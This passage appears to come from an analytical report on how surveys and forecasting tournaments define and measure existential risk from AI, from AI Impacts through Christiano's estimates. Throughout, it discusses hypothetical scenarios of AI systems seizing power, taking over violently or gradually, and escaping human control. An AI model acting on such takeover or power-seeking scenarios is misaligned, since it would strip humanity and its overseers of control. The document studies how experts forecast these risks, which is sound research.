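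The researchers assigned the three versions at random, so the groups should have held similar opinions beforehand. Any difference between their answers that is too large for chance must come from the wording. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, suggests that this design also misled some critics. Although 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions, only a quarter answered the 100-year version, and these critics may have concluded that the others skipped it.

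The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. A journalist could accurately describe the same 1,321 answers as a 5% risk (the median) or a 16% risk (the mean).

### A narrower event with a higher probability

AI could cause extinction or disempowerment without anyone losing control of it, for example if somebody used an obedient AI to design a biological weapon. The chance of catastrophe through loss of control therefore can't be higher than the chance of catastrophe from AI advances in general, but in both years the median estimate for the narrower event was twice as high.

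Different people answered the two versions, so the difference could arise without anyone contradicting themselves. Chance is a poor explanation, because the 2023 means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error, and random assignment alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The medians exaggerate the difference, though. Across the three versions, the share of people answering 10% or more ranged only from 41% to 51%. If most people answer in round numbers, a modest shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%.

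A likely explanation is that naming a specific cause makes an event easier to imagine. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people gave a higher probability to a deadly flood set off by a Californian earthquake than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. Mentioning loss of control may have had the same effect on AI researchers, many of whom don't know the arguments for expecting it. Field (2025) found in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that only 21% of AI experts in a survey had heard of instrumental convergence, the usual reason for thinking that AI might try to seize power.

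Some respondents may also have misread the question, assuming that humans would be unable to control AI and estimating only how likely extinction or disempowerment would then be.

AI Impacts combines the three versions by reasoning that people who give at least a 5% chance to catastrophe within 100 years, or through one particular cause, must give at least 5% to catastrophe at any time and from any cause. The answers about losing control show that respondents, as a group, don't follow this logic. But AI Impacts doesn't need the argument, because the median answer to the general version was also 5%.

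The question with five outcomes produced a similar puzzle. In 2023, the mean probability given to an "extremely bad" effect was 9%, compared with 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances. The first figure should, if anything, have been higher, because an "extremely bad" effect should include extinction and most kinds of severe disempowerment, and respondents were already assuming that very advanced AI would exist. Perhaps people gave lower figures because they also had to assign probability to four other outcomes.

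### How much of the 5% is extinction

Grace and colleagues present these results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", although all three versions include disempowerment. They suggest, based on the close medians for the different questions, that people who gave probability to "extremely bad" outcomes mostly had extinction or severe disempowerment in mind. Similar medians are weak evidence of this, because two people can both answer 5% when one is thinking of engineered pandemics and the other of permanent dictatorship.

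In a later, more cautious account, AI Impacts says it used the wider wording because it was interested in outcomes that effectively end humanity, even if some people survive. As a result, nobody knows how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction. Grace thinks the share may be low, because some respondents wrote about other risks in their comments, and says that simplifying the results to a "risk of extinction" can be misleading.

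The phrase "similarly permanent and severe" leaves unclear which outcomes count besides extinction. For example, people might live comfortably under AI but have no say in their future. That outcome is about as severe as possible if severity means how much power people lose, but it may not count if severity means how bad the outcome is for them, since most people would much rather live that way than die.

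"The human species" is also ambiguous. If a dictator used AI to rule permanently, nearly all humans would lose their power, but a human would still be in charge. In another part of the 2023 survey, 73% of respondents said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern over the next 30 years. They didn't give a probability, so this result doesn't show whether they included such rulers in their other answers.

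### Whether the questions suggest the answer

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Respondents who would never have brought up extinction themselves may feel they should give a number above zero when asked about it.

AI Impacts has evidence against some forms of bias. Its survey invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people who worried about extinction had little extra reason to take part. About half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. The median answer was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

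AI Impacts also points to the similar medians across its four wordings. But all four mention human extinction, so comparing them can't show how people would have answered without that prompt. Answers to the question about loss of control suggest that prompts do affect responses.

In an experiment, Ezra Karger and colleagues found that college graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning. If AI researchers reacted the same way, their 5% estimate would mean very little.

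Grace replies that a person who believed the chance was 0.0001% would probably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also knows of only one experiment that found such a large effect. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, though they may have thought about it because they were already worried. The reply makes it unlikely that thousands of researchers meant "one in a million" and typed "5", but it doesn't show that they had a settled opinion before they saw the question.

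### Later surveys and other respondents

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 and described its results as "coming soon" in the *FAQ*. On 16 November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 figures as its benchmark. The study put the AI Impacts question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. The models' answers are poor independent evidence about the risk, because their training text probably included human estimates, perhaps including the results of these surveys. Like the survey answers, they are also hard to interpret, because each model gave a single number for extinction and disempowerment together.

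*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This result can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe, because one researcher might want to slow down because of a 1% chance of extinction and another because of job losses.

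Almost the same words can also produce very different answers from different people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a public event at Harvard answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023. The organisers had also added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded" and replaced free numerical answers with ranges. Those changes may have had some effect, but the choice of audience is the more obvious reason for the gap.

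### Asking about lost value

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, asked about the value of the future rather than "extinction" or "disempowerment". In 2021 he sent two questions to 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity hadn't done enough technical research on AI safety. He then asked how likely the same loss was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%.

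The two questions cover different failures. A researcher who thinks no amount of technical work could make superintelligence safe might give a low answer to the first and a high answer to the second. Neither question covers a dictator whose AI does exactly what he wants, unless better technical research would have stopped him.

Bensinger's wording is close to the definitions that Greaves and others base on lost value, and it has the same problem with thresholds. People disagreed about whether a future has to lose 10% or 90% of its value to be "drastically" worse, and the same researcher might give a much higher answer under the 10% reading than under the 90% reading. The words "than it could have been" also do not specify the baseline.

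### Dividing catastrophe into scenarios

In a survey published in 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked people who worked on AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely various scenarios were to have caused it. They received 75 responses.

Two of the scenarios were takeovers, one by a single superintelligent system that quickly becomes powerful enough to dominate the world and the other by AI systems that seek influence. In another, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals people care about, and humans gradually lose influence over the future. The remaining two were a war that AI helps cause and deliberate misuse of AI. Respondents could also assign some of their probability to unlisted scenarios.

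Asking what share of AI catastrophes each scenario would account for distinguishes slow loss of control from catastrophes that people cause on purpose, which a single figure would combine. To get the absolute risk of a scenario, its share must be multiplied by the total risk of an AI catastrophe. If a respondent thinks gradual loss of influence would account for 15% of AI catastrophes and puts the total risk at 20%, the risk from that scenario is 3%. If the total risk is 2%, it is 0.3%.

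The scenarios also overlap. Two countries at war might give AI control of their weapons, and the AI systems might then take over. A respondent could count this as a war, as a takeover or as both. Clarke and colleagues dealt with one overlap by defining misuse to exclude wars that would not have happened without AI, but they couldn't separate every combination of causes.

The overlap makes answers harder to compare. Two respondents might agree that 30% of AI catastrophes would begin with a war and end in an AI takeover. If one counts these as war and the other as takeover, their figures for war will differ by 30 percentage points even though they expect the same events. If they count them under both headings, each respondent's figures could add up to more than 100%.

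### The 2026 summit survey

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk, surveyed people due to attend. They asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" They published the answers of the 59 respondents who gave permission.

The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Answers between 20% and 29% were the most common, but nine people gave 70% or more.

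Respondents also estimated when there would be a 50% chance of AGI, which the survey defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Their median date was 2033. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation between date and risk was only −0.25, so expected dates could account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

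The summit question was wider than the AI Impacts version in two ways. It didn't mention AI as the cause, so a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that killed everyone would also count. One respondent expected most of the risk to come from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had broken down. The question also left out the word "severe", so respondents could more easily count a future in which people live comfortably under AI rule. But it had a deadline, whereas most of the AI researchers had answered a version without one.

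Respondents' comments show that they read "disempowerment" in incompatible ways. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another decided that humans would not be disempowered as long as their considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if people like those alive today had disappeared. A third counted only futures in which humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived, and so excluded a future in which people deliberately empower successors that keep many of their values.

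Another person asked how much control most people have over their own time even today. One respondent expected disempowerment to make extinction likely too, because handing control to AI would probably go badly however people tried to align it. On that view, the distinction between the two outcomes matters much less.

These readings can change an answer considerably. An attendee might give extinction an 8% chance and a permanent AI takeover without extinction a 20% chance, and expect human values to survive in half of those takeovers. That attendee would answer 28% if every takeover counts, but 18% if a takeover counts only when human values are lost. Averaging the published answers doesn't remove the problem, because nobody knows how many people used each reading.

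Critics focused on who was surveyed. One argued that the organisers had chosen people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, encouraged them to read memos by leading proponents of those ideas, and presented their answers as the views of leaders across the field. The critic guessed that the people at the summit represented about 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

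An organiser accepted that the event selected people who took existential risk seriously, but replied that many had probably completed the survey before reading the memos, and had formed their opinions long before that. This is a reasonable response to the concern that the memos changed people's answers, but it doesn't address the selection of attendees or the further selection of those who let the organisers publish their responses.

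Another critic thought the survey gave too little weight to several groups, including academic machine learning researchers and people who campaign for a pause in AI development. An attendee thought about half of these groups were decently represented. The critic also objected to averaging the views of the field's few real intellectual leaders with those of everyone else who attended. People who think the risk is tiny also rarely become leaders in reducing it. The 25% median is therefore useful evidence of what committed people in the field believe, but comparing it with the AI researchers' 5% can't show that opinion has become more pessimistic since 2023.

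### What each wording captures

The table compares the wordings using the seven test outcomes. In each case, AI is assumed to cause the outcome before 2100, so that causes and deadlines don't affect the comparison. The column for Bensinger uses his second question, about AI that doesn't do what its deployers intended.

| Outcome | AI Impacts: "extremely bad" | AI Impacts: extinction or severe disempowerment | AI Impacts: the same, from inability to control AI | Bensinger: future "drastically less" valuable | Clarke and colleagues: scenarios | Summit: extinction or permanent disempowerment |
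|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless someone ordered it | Yes, unless someone ordered it | Yes, as takeover or misuse | Yes |
| 2. AI rules, people live comfortably | Depends on the respondent's values | Depends on "severe" | Depends on "severe" | Yes, if enough value is lost | Yes, if it is an existential catastrophe | Yes, but some respondents require values to be lost |
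| 3. Control passes to AI gradually | As for 2 | As for 2 | As for 2, if people can't take control back | Not if every AI does what its deployer wants | Yes, as gradual loss of influence | As for 2 |
| 4. A small group rules permanently | Probably | Unclear, since some humans keep power | No, if the group controls its AI | No, if the AI obeys the group | Yes, as misuse | Unclear, since some humans keep power |
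| 5. Civilisation stays near today's level | Probably not | No, if people keep control | No, if people keep control | Only if AI failures cause it | Only as an unlisted scenario | No, if people keep control |
| 6. Collapse without recovery | Yes | Perhaps, if survivors count as disempowered | Perhaps, if uncontrolled AI caused it | Yes, if unintended AI behaviour caused it | Yes, as war, misuse or an unlisted scenario | Perhaps, if survivors count as disempowered |
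| 7. Deliberate handover to AI successors | No, if the respondent approves | Unclear | No, if people could have kept control | No, if the successors do as intended | No, if the future keeps its value | Respondents disagree |

Only the survey by Clarke and colleagues clearly includes permanent rule by a small group, which it counts as misuse. At the summit, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted the field to devote more resources to preventing people from using AI to take over, but their risk estimates don't show how many counted such a takeover as "human disempowerment".

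## How forecasting tournaments make the outcomes measurable

People at the 2026 summit disagreed about what "disempowerment" meant, and the question gave them no way to settle it. Forecasting tournaments try to avoid this by asking about measurable outcomes, such as deaths, survivors and economic output. But none of these would have to change if AI ruled over people who lived comfortably.

The usual reason for defining a catastrophe by a number, such as a death toll, is so that forecasts of it can be scored. A common scoring method records the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between the outcome and the forecast. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. To use this method, someone has to judge whether the event happened. They can do this for "more than 10% of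 people died" because governments record deaths, but for "humanity lost most of its potential" they would first have to agree on how valuable the future could have been.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes doesn't work for the largest disasters, even when the threshold is clear. Nobody could collect a prize for predicting extinction, and few people will wait until 2100 for any other prize. A tournament in 2022 therefore paid bonuses partly for predicting what other participants would forecast. Organisers could score a question about lost potential in the same way, since they would only need the other participants' answers. For questions this distant, the main benefit of a threshold is that everyone forecasts the same event.

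### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to forecast rare and distant events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record on short-range questions. The participants worked in teams to forecast a long list of events and tried to persuade one another.

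The tournament's definitions of extinction and catastrophe are still in use. Extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive, and a catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the median forecasts for disasters that AI causes by 2100.

| AI-caused event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
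|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |

The experts' median estimate was four times as high for catastrophe as for extinction, and the superforecasters' was almost six times as high. The difference between the groups was even larger, with the experts' median for extinction about eight times the superforecasters'.

Neither of the tournament's thresholds matches the usual definitions of existential catastrophe. A war that killed a billion people would count as a catastrophe even if the survivors rebuilt everything within 20 years. A permanent AI takeover that killed nobody would not meet either threshold.

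A forecast of existential risk can be higher than the forecasts of both extinction and catastrophe, because an existential catastrophe might kill fewer than 10% of people. For example, a forecaster might give extinction a 3% chance, catastrophe a 12% chance, and a permanent takeover without mass deaths a 15% chance. If that takeover would destroy most of the future's value, the forecaster's estimate of existential risk is at least 18%. One reader of the results assumed that existential risk would fall between the extinction and catastrophe figures, which would be right if every existential catastrophe killed at least 10% of people.

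The tournament also covered disasters from any cause. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others.

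The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates. They might have had better judgement in general, but predicting colleagues' forecasts in 2022 is a very different task from predicting the year 2100.

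### Adding collapse without recovery

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller study to find out why the two sides disagreed. It chose 22 people because they already disagreed strongly. Eleven were "concerned", mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. Staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), had recommended many of them. The other 11 were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Because of this selection, the two groups' medians reveal little about how common either view is.

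The participants forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues counted any of three outcomes:

- humanity goes extinct;
- world output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years, beginning before 2100;
- the human population stays below one million for at least a million years, beginning before 2100.

The 2023 study treats survivors differently from the 2022 tournament. If 4,000 people survived a disaster and their descendants repopulated the Earth, the disaster would have counted as an extinction in the tournament but not as an existential catastrophe in the study. If 500,000 people survived and never recovered, it would have counted as an existential catastrophe in the study, but the tournament would not have classed it as an extinction.

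World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion, so the economic threshold of $1 trillion a year requires a fall of roughly 99%. One sceptic raised their risk estimate from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly because they noticed that collapses counted as well as immediate extinction. They later lowered it to 0.2%, partly because they worked out that so little output would mean the death of at least 85% of people. That is roughly consistent with the World Bank's poverty line at the time, $2.15 a day, at which $1 trillion a year would support about 1.3 billion people, or 16% of the 2022 population.

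The threshold is low enough to exclude some permanent collapses. By the usual historical estimates, the world economy first produced $1 trillion a year, in today's money, around the eighteenth century, when it had almost no modern industry. A collapse might therefore not count if survivors rebuilt an economy of that size but remained permanently at preindustrial technology, even though MacAskill had this kind of collapse in mind in his own estimates.

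Nobody can observe a million years, so each forecaster has to judge whether people would recover. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing a collapse this deep, and that recovery would be 98% likely, should add only 0.1 percentage points to their extinction forecast. For people who expect recovery, the study's definition is in practice nearly the same as extinction alone.

Other conditions depend on opinion too. AI would count as the cause only if more than 80% of a panel of the funder's researchers believed the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. Half of the panel would work on global health and half on long-term risks. The study would not count it as a catastrophe if all humans chose to become digital, even though biological humans would cease to exist.

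The two groups' forecasts hardly changed over eight weeks of reading, online argument and video calls. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Final forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned.

One of the largest changes came from how the outcome was defined. A concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after deciding that AI might take over without people immediately dying out, and tentatively gave such takeovers a 10% chance. A reader who saw only the two forecasts might wrongly conclude that this participant had become less worried about losing control to AI.

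The researchers also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The medians were 32% for the concerned and 1% for the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues describe these forecasts as closer than those for existential catastrophe. The ratio between the medians is smaller, at 32 to 1 compared with about 170 to 1, but the gap is larger, at 31 percentage points compared with about 20.

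### Takeovers that the 2023 definition leaves out

One commenter on the study thought its definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He expected the economy to grow enormously under AI control rather than collapse, and he expected whoever was in charge to keep some humans alive.

In one of his scenarios, AI systems seize power violently, kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, and leave the survivors perhaps a billionth of all resources. If the AI has settled much of space, even that share could support a very large population. In another scenario, AI systems win legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning nearly everything. In both cases, world output and population stay far above the study's thresholds.

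If somebody gives the study's version of existential catastrophe a 5% chance and accepts the commenter's ratio, in which that version covers a quarter of the takeover risk, their total risk from takeover is 20%. The concerned group's median is also 20%, but it answers the narrower question, so comparing the two figures would hide a fourfold disagreement about extinction and collapse.

The ratio is one person's opinion, and the participant who moved from 65% to 55% had a very different one. Adding 10% for takeovers that people survive to that 55% forecast gives a total of 65%, and the study's definition covers about 85% of that total. The organisers had wanted a definition closer to Ord's but could not find satisfactory conditions for a permanent dystopia or for the destruction of long-term potential. Their concerned advisers thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk.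 People evidently disagree about that, so no single multiplier can convert the study's numbers into total existential risk.

### A wider set of disasters over 1,000 years

After a participant suggested asking about more outcomes, the researchers added a survey that grouped extinction with two milder disasters that AI or its misuse might cause. One was the human population falling below half its 2023 level. The other was very low well-being, defined as the typical country scoring below 4 out of 10 when its people rated their lives. In 2020–2022, the typical country was Bolivia, which scored about 5.7.

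The concerned group's median for at least one of these disasters over the next 1,000 years was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. The two groups' estimates had previously differed more than 100-fold, but the narrower gap may not come only from adding outcomes, because the survey also extended the deadline by more than 900 years.

| Forecast | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
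| Any disaster in the wider set by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any in the wider set, 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any in the wider set, 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any in the wider set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The figures for 2100 partly separate the effect of adding outcomes from that of extending the deadline. Adding outcomes while keeping the deadline cuts the ratio between the camps from about 170 to 1 to less than 5 to 1, which is most of its total fall, but widens the gap from 20 to 27 percentage points. Extending the deadline then narrows the gap to ten points, almost entirely because the sceptics' total rises.

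This doesn't show the effect of a longer deadline by itself, because nobody forecast the original definition over 1,000 years. But one sceptic said that their view of existential risk from AI would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later. If others felt the same, a longer deadline alone might have brought the camps' forecasts closer together.

The two groups also disagreed about which disasters were more likely. The concerned group's median probabilities of extinction by 2100 were 12% for AI causing it intentionally, 3% for AI causing it by accident and 0.5% for people using AI to cause it. The sceptics gave all three together less than 0.1%. For the population halving without extinction, the sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 5%.

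The sceptics were more pessimistic than the concerned about very low well-being. They gave a 4% chance to people deliberately using AI to cause this kind of harm, for example through a global surveillance state, while the concerned gave it 2%. The sceptics gave another 2.5% to AI lowering well-being without anyone directing it to, compared with 1% among the concerned. The sceptics' medians for the separate outcomes add up almost exactly to their 7.6% median for the whole set, though medians don't have to add up this way. About 6.5 of those 7.6 percentage points come from futures in which most people are alive but have very low well-being.

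The added disasters don't have to be permanent. If AI helped start a war in 2060 that killed half of humanity, the war would count even if the population recovered by 2150. A surveillance state that lowered well-being far enough would also count, even if it later fell. The 40% and 30% are not estimates of existential risk, because both include disasters from which people recover.

The survey has no category for comfortable disempowerment. Its best outcome requires that powerful AI is in use, well-being is above 8 out of 10, and the population has not halved. The concerned group gave this a 38% chance by 2100 and the sceptics 13.5%. A future in which an AI had taken permanent control of the world but looked after people well would meet all of these conditions. The survey also has no separate category for stagnation. A permanent ban on AI and AI that cost too much to run would both fall under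 "powerful AI is developed but not widely deployed", to which the sceptics gave 20.4% and the concerned group 4%.

### When AI displaces humans

Participants in the 2023 study gave the year in which they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future and had at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

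The concerned group's date is a useful check on its 20% forecast. Someone who gave the group's median answer to both questions would put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at only 20%. If the date means the year by which they think displacement is at least 50% likely, they must also put at least 30% on futures in which AI has displaced humans without what the study counts as an existential catastrophe. These could be takeovers that leave people comfortable, or futures in which people gladly let AI run things.

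Some participants said they did not necessarily regard displacement as bad. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its definition of AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good. Under the definition, people who freely chose to rely on AI advisers could count as displaced, and it is unclear whether a merger of humans and AI would count.

The sceptics gave a median 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. Yet the sceptics expected another 350 years to pass before AI dominated the world. Some thought the remaining tasks would be important and would still need people. Others thought AI would need much better robots to gain control over physical resources, or that people would decide not to use it widely.

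### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The ninth round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and kept the 2022 threshold of more than 10% of people dying within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts under two scenarios for 2030. AI is a capable assistant to human workers in the slow-progress scenario, and matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks in the rapid-progress one.

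| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 

Both figures for 2100 are below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 for the same threshold, even though the rapid scenario assumes far more capable AI than existed then. This is weak evidence that experts have become less worried, because the institute recruited the two groups differently.

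Some panel members thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to act before AI could kill 10% of humanity. The 10% threshold matters a great deal on this view because it excludes those smaller disasters, even one that killed 5% of people, or about 400 million.

With a much lower threshold, superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, while experts gave 62%. In these studies, the two groups differ mostly about the most extreme outcomes.

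The panel also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be classed as authoritarian in the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index in 2040. Two currently are, China and Russia. The median expert expected little change overall, but gave about a 25% chance of at least four and a 5% chance of at least five if AI progress is rapid. Reaching four would mean that two of the eight democracies now in the group had become authoritarian.

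This is only a partial indicator of lock-in, since the democracies could recover. It could also miss the worst case. If a small group used AI to take over the United States and then dominated the world permanently, the count might rise only from two to three.

### Other stand-ins

A small pilot by METR (2025), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, used several other measures. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chances of disasters on the scale of Covid-19 and of world energy use halving or doubling within a year. For each of the pilot's four extreme events, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

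Energy use would reveal a sudden change in civilisation even if nobody died, but a doubling could mean either that people had become very rich or that an AI had taken over and was building factories for its own purposes. METR chose these measures as signs of rapid growth and instability, and they don't show who benefits.

A study by two MIT groups included political damage in its threshold for a catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the study's 272 experts counted an event as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The last condition could include a dictatorship that killed few people, though somebody would have to judge how much damage was enough. The financial condition is far easier to meet. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion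 in losses in 2005 without threatening humanity's long-term future.

### The thresholds and the seven outcomes

The table applies the main thresholds to the test outcomes, assuming that AI causes each one before the relevant deadline.

| Outcome | Fewer than 5,000 people (2022) | Over 10% dead in five years (2022, 2026) | Extinction or million-year collapse (2023) | Extinction, halved population or very low well-being (2023) | AI displaces humans (2023) | More authoritarian governments (2026) |
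|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless people were directing the AI | No |
| 2. AI rules, people live comfortably | No | Only if the takeover kills enough people | No | Only if the takeover halves the population | Yes | Unclear |
| 3. Control passes to AI gradually | No | No | No | Only if people become miserable | Yes, eventually | Only if governments become authoritarian |
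| 4. A small group rules permanently | No | Only if it kills enough people | No, unless output or population collapses | Yes, if well-being falls far enough | No, if the group controls its AI | Partly, but permanence doesn't matter |
| 5. Civilisation stays near today's level | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| 6. Collapse without recovery | Only if almost nobody survives | Yes, if deaths are fast enough | Yes, if output or population stays low enough | Yes, if population or well-being falls far enough | Probably not | Unclear |
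| 7. Deliberate handover to AI successors | No, while people survive | No | No, while people survive or if all choose to become digital | No, if people live well | Yes | Unclear |

Stagnation near today's level meets none of the thresholds. Only the displacement question reliably includes comfortable AI rule and gradual loss of control, but it also includes a handover of control that people chose and would still endorse.

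The commenter who thought the 2023 definition too narrow suggested a test of control that might work better. AI would count as in control if it could easily kill or torture humans at will. To exclude AI successors that people welcomed, he also required that either nobody had intended the AI systems to take over, or the people who appointed them would later think it would have been much better to keep control or to align the AI more closely with their values.

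The first condition concerns what an AI could do, which may be hard to establish if it never tries. The second depends on people's judgement after the AI has gained power, when it might be able to influence what they think. In the 2023 study, a panel was to decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe. A panel could also decide whether these two conditions held, but its members might not be free to answer honestly under a powerful AI.

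## How individual estimates divide takeover, death and other failures

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano answered several versions of the question "what's the probability of a really bad outcome from AI?" in one place, because people had misread figures he gave on a podcast.

### Three headline numbers from one person

Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover. He also gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of AI becoming powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in that period.

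Christiano's 22% for takeover combines a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over with a 7% chance that those systems don't, but build smarter ones that eventually do. His 20% for mass deaths combines 11% for deaths through a takeover with 9% for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war. His 46% total is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass deaths from other causes, and 15% for failures such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or people driving themselves crazy.

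Splitting these figures into futures that don't overlap makes them easier to compare.

| Future | Probability | AI takeover | Most humans die | Irreversible damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die | 11% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI takes over and most humans survive | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most humans die without a takeover | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Another permanent failure | 15% | No | No | Yes |
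| None of these | 54% | No | No | No |
| **Total counted** | | **22%** | **20%** | **46%** |

Christiano gives a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that time. He could truthfully have given either figure when asked about AI risk. More than half of the larger figure, 26 points, comes from futures in which most people are still alive at the end of the ten years. One reader had believed that Christiano's number was closer to 20% than to 50%.

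None of the three is an estimate of extinction. Christiano used "most humans die" to mean that more than half do. He called the 9% "additional extinction probability" when he added up the 46%, but later told a reader who asked that he had been imprecise. He had assumed that a disaster killing most people without a takeover would usually kill everyone. If a third of these disasters left survivors who rebuilt, the 46% would fall to 43%.

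The table may also slightly understate how likely Christiano thinks a takeover is to kill most people. He expects almost all takeovers to happen within ten years of powerful AI, but the deaths might come later. A reader pointed out that if, in a further 3% of futures, one of these takeovers killed most people after the ten years, the share of takeovers that kill most people would rise from half to 64% (14 out of 22).

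Christiano warned that he might say 33% one day and 66% another, and that his numbers have about "0.5 significant figures". The difference between 20% and 22% is therefore meaningless, but the one between 22% and 46% is more informative because 46% covers every takeover plus other failures he takes seriously.

His figures already allow for the efforts people will make to prevent a takeover. Without those efforts, he would raise his 15% estimate for takeover by human-built AI systems to about 50%. Someone who quotes a "risk from AI" without stating this condition could therefore overstate or understate it by more than a factor of three.

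Another researcher, replying to Christiano, gave a 33% chance that the future wouldn't fit any of his categories, an option most surveys don't offer. He divided the rest into 24% for takeover, about 7% for catastrophic misuse and 36% for things going fine. He thought many humans would live reasonable lives in about half of the takeovers.

People can also give similar estimates for extinction but very different ones for doom. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put his p(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. A reader of Christiano's list put them at 60% and 10%. The reader's p(doom) is five times Buterin's, though their extinction figures are close, because most of the doom the reader expects either comes after 2050 or leaves people alive.

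### Christiano's 2026 figures

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He thought AI might soon do all AI research, and that six months of this could improve algorithms more than the previous decade had.

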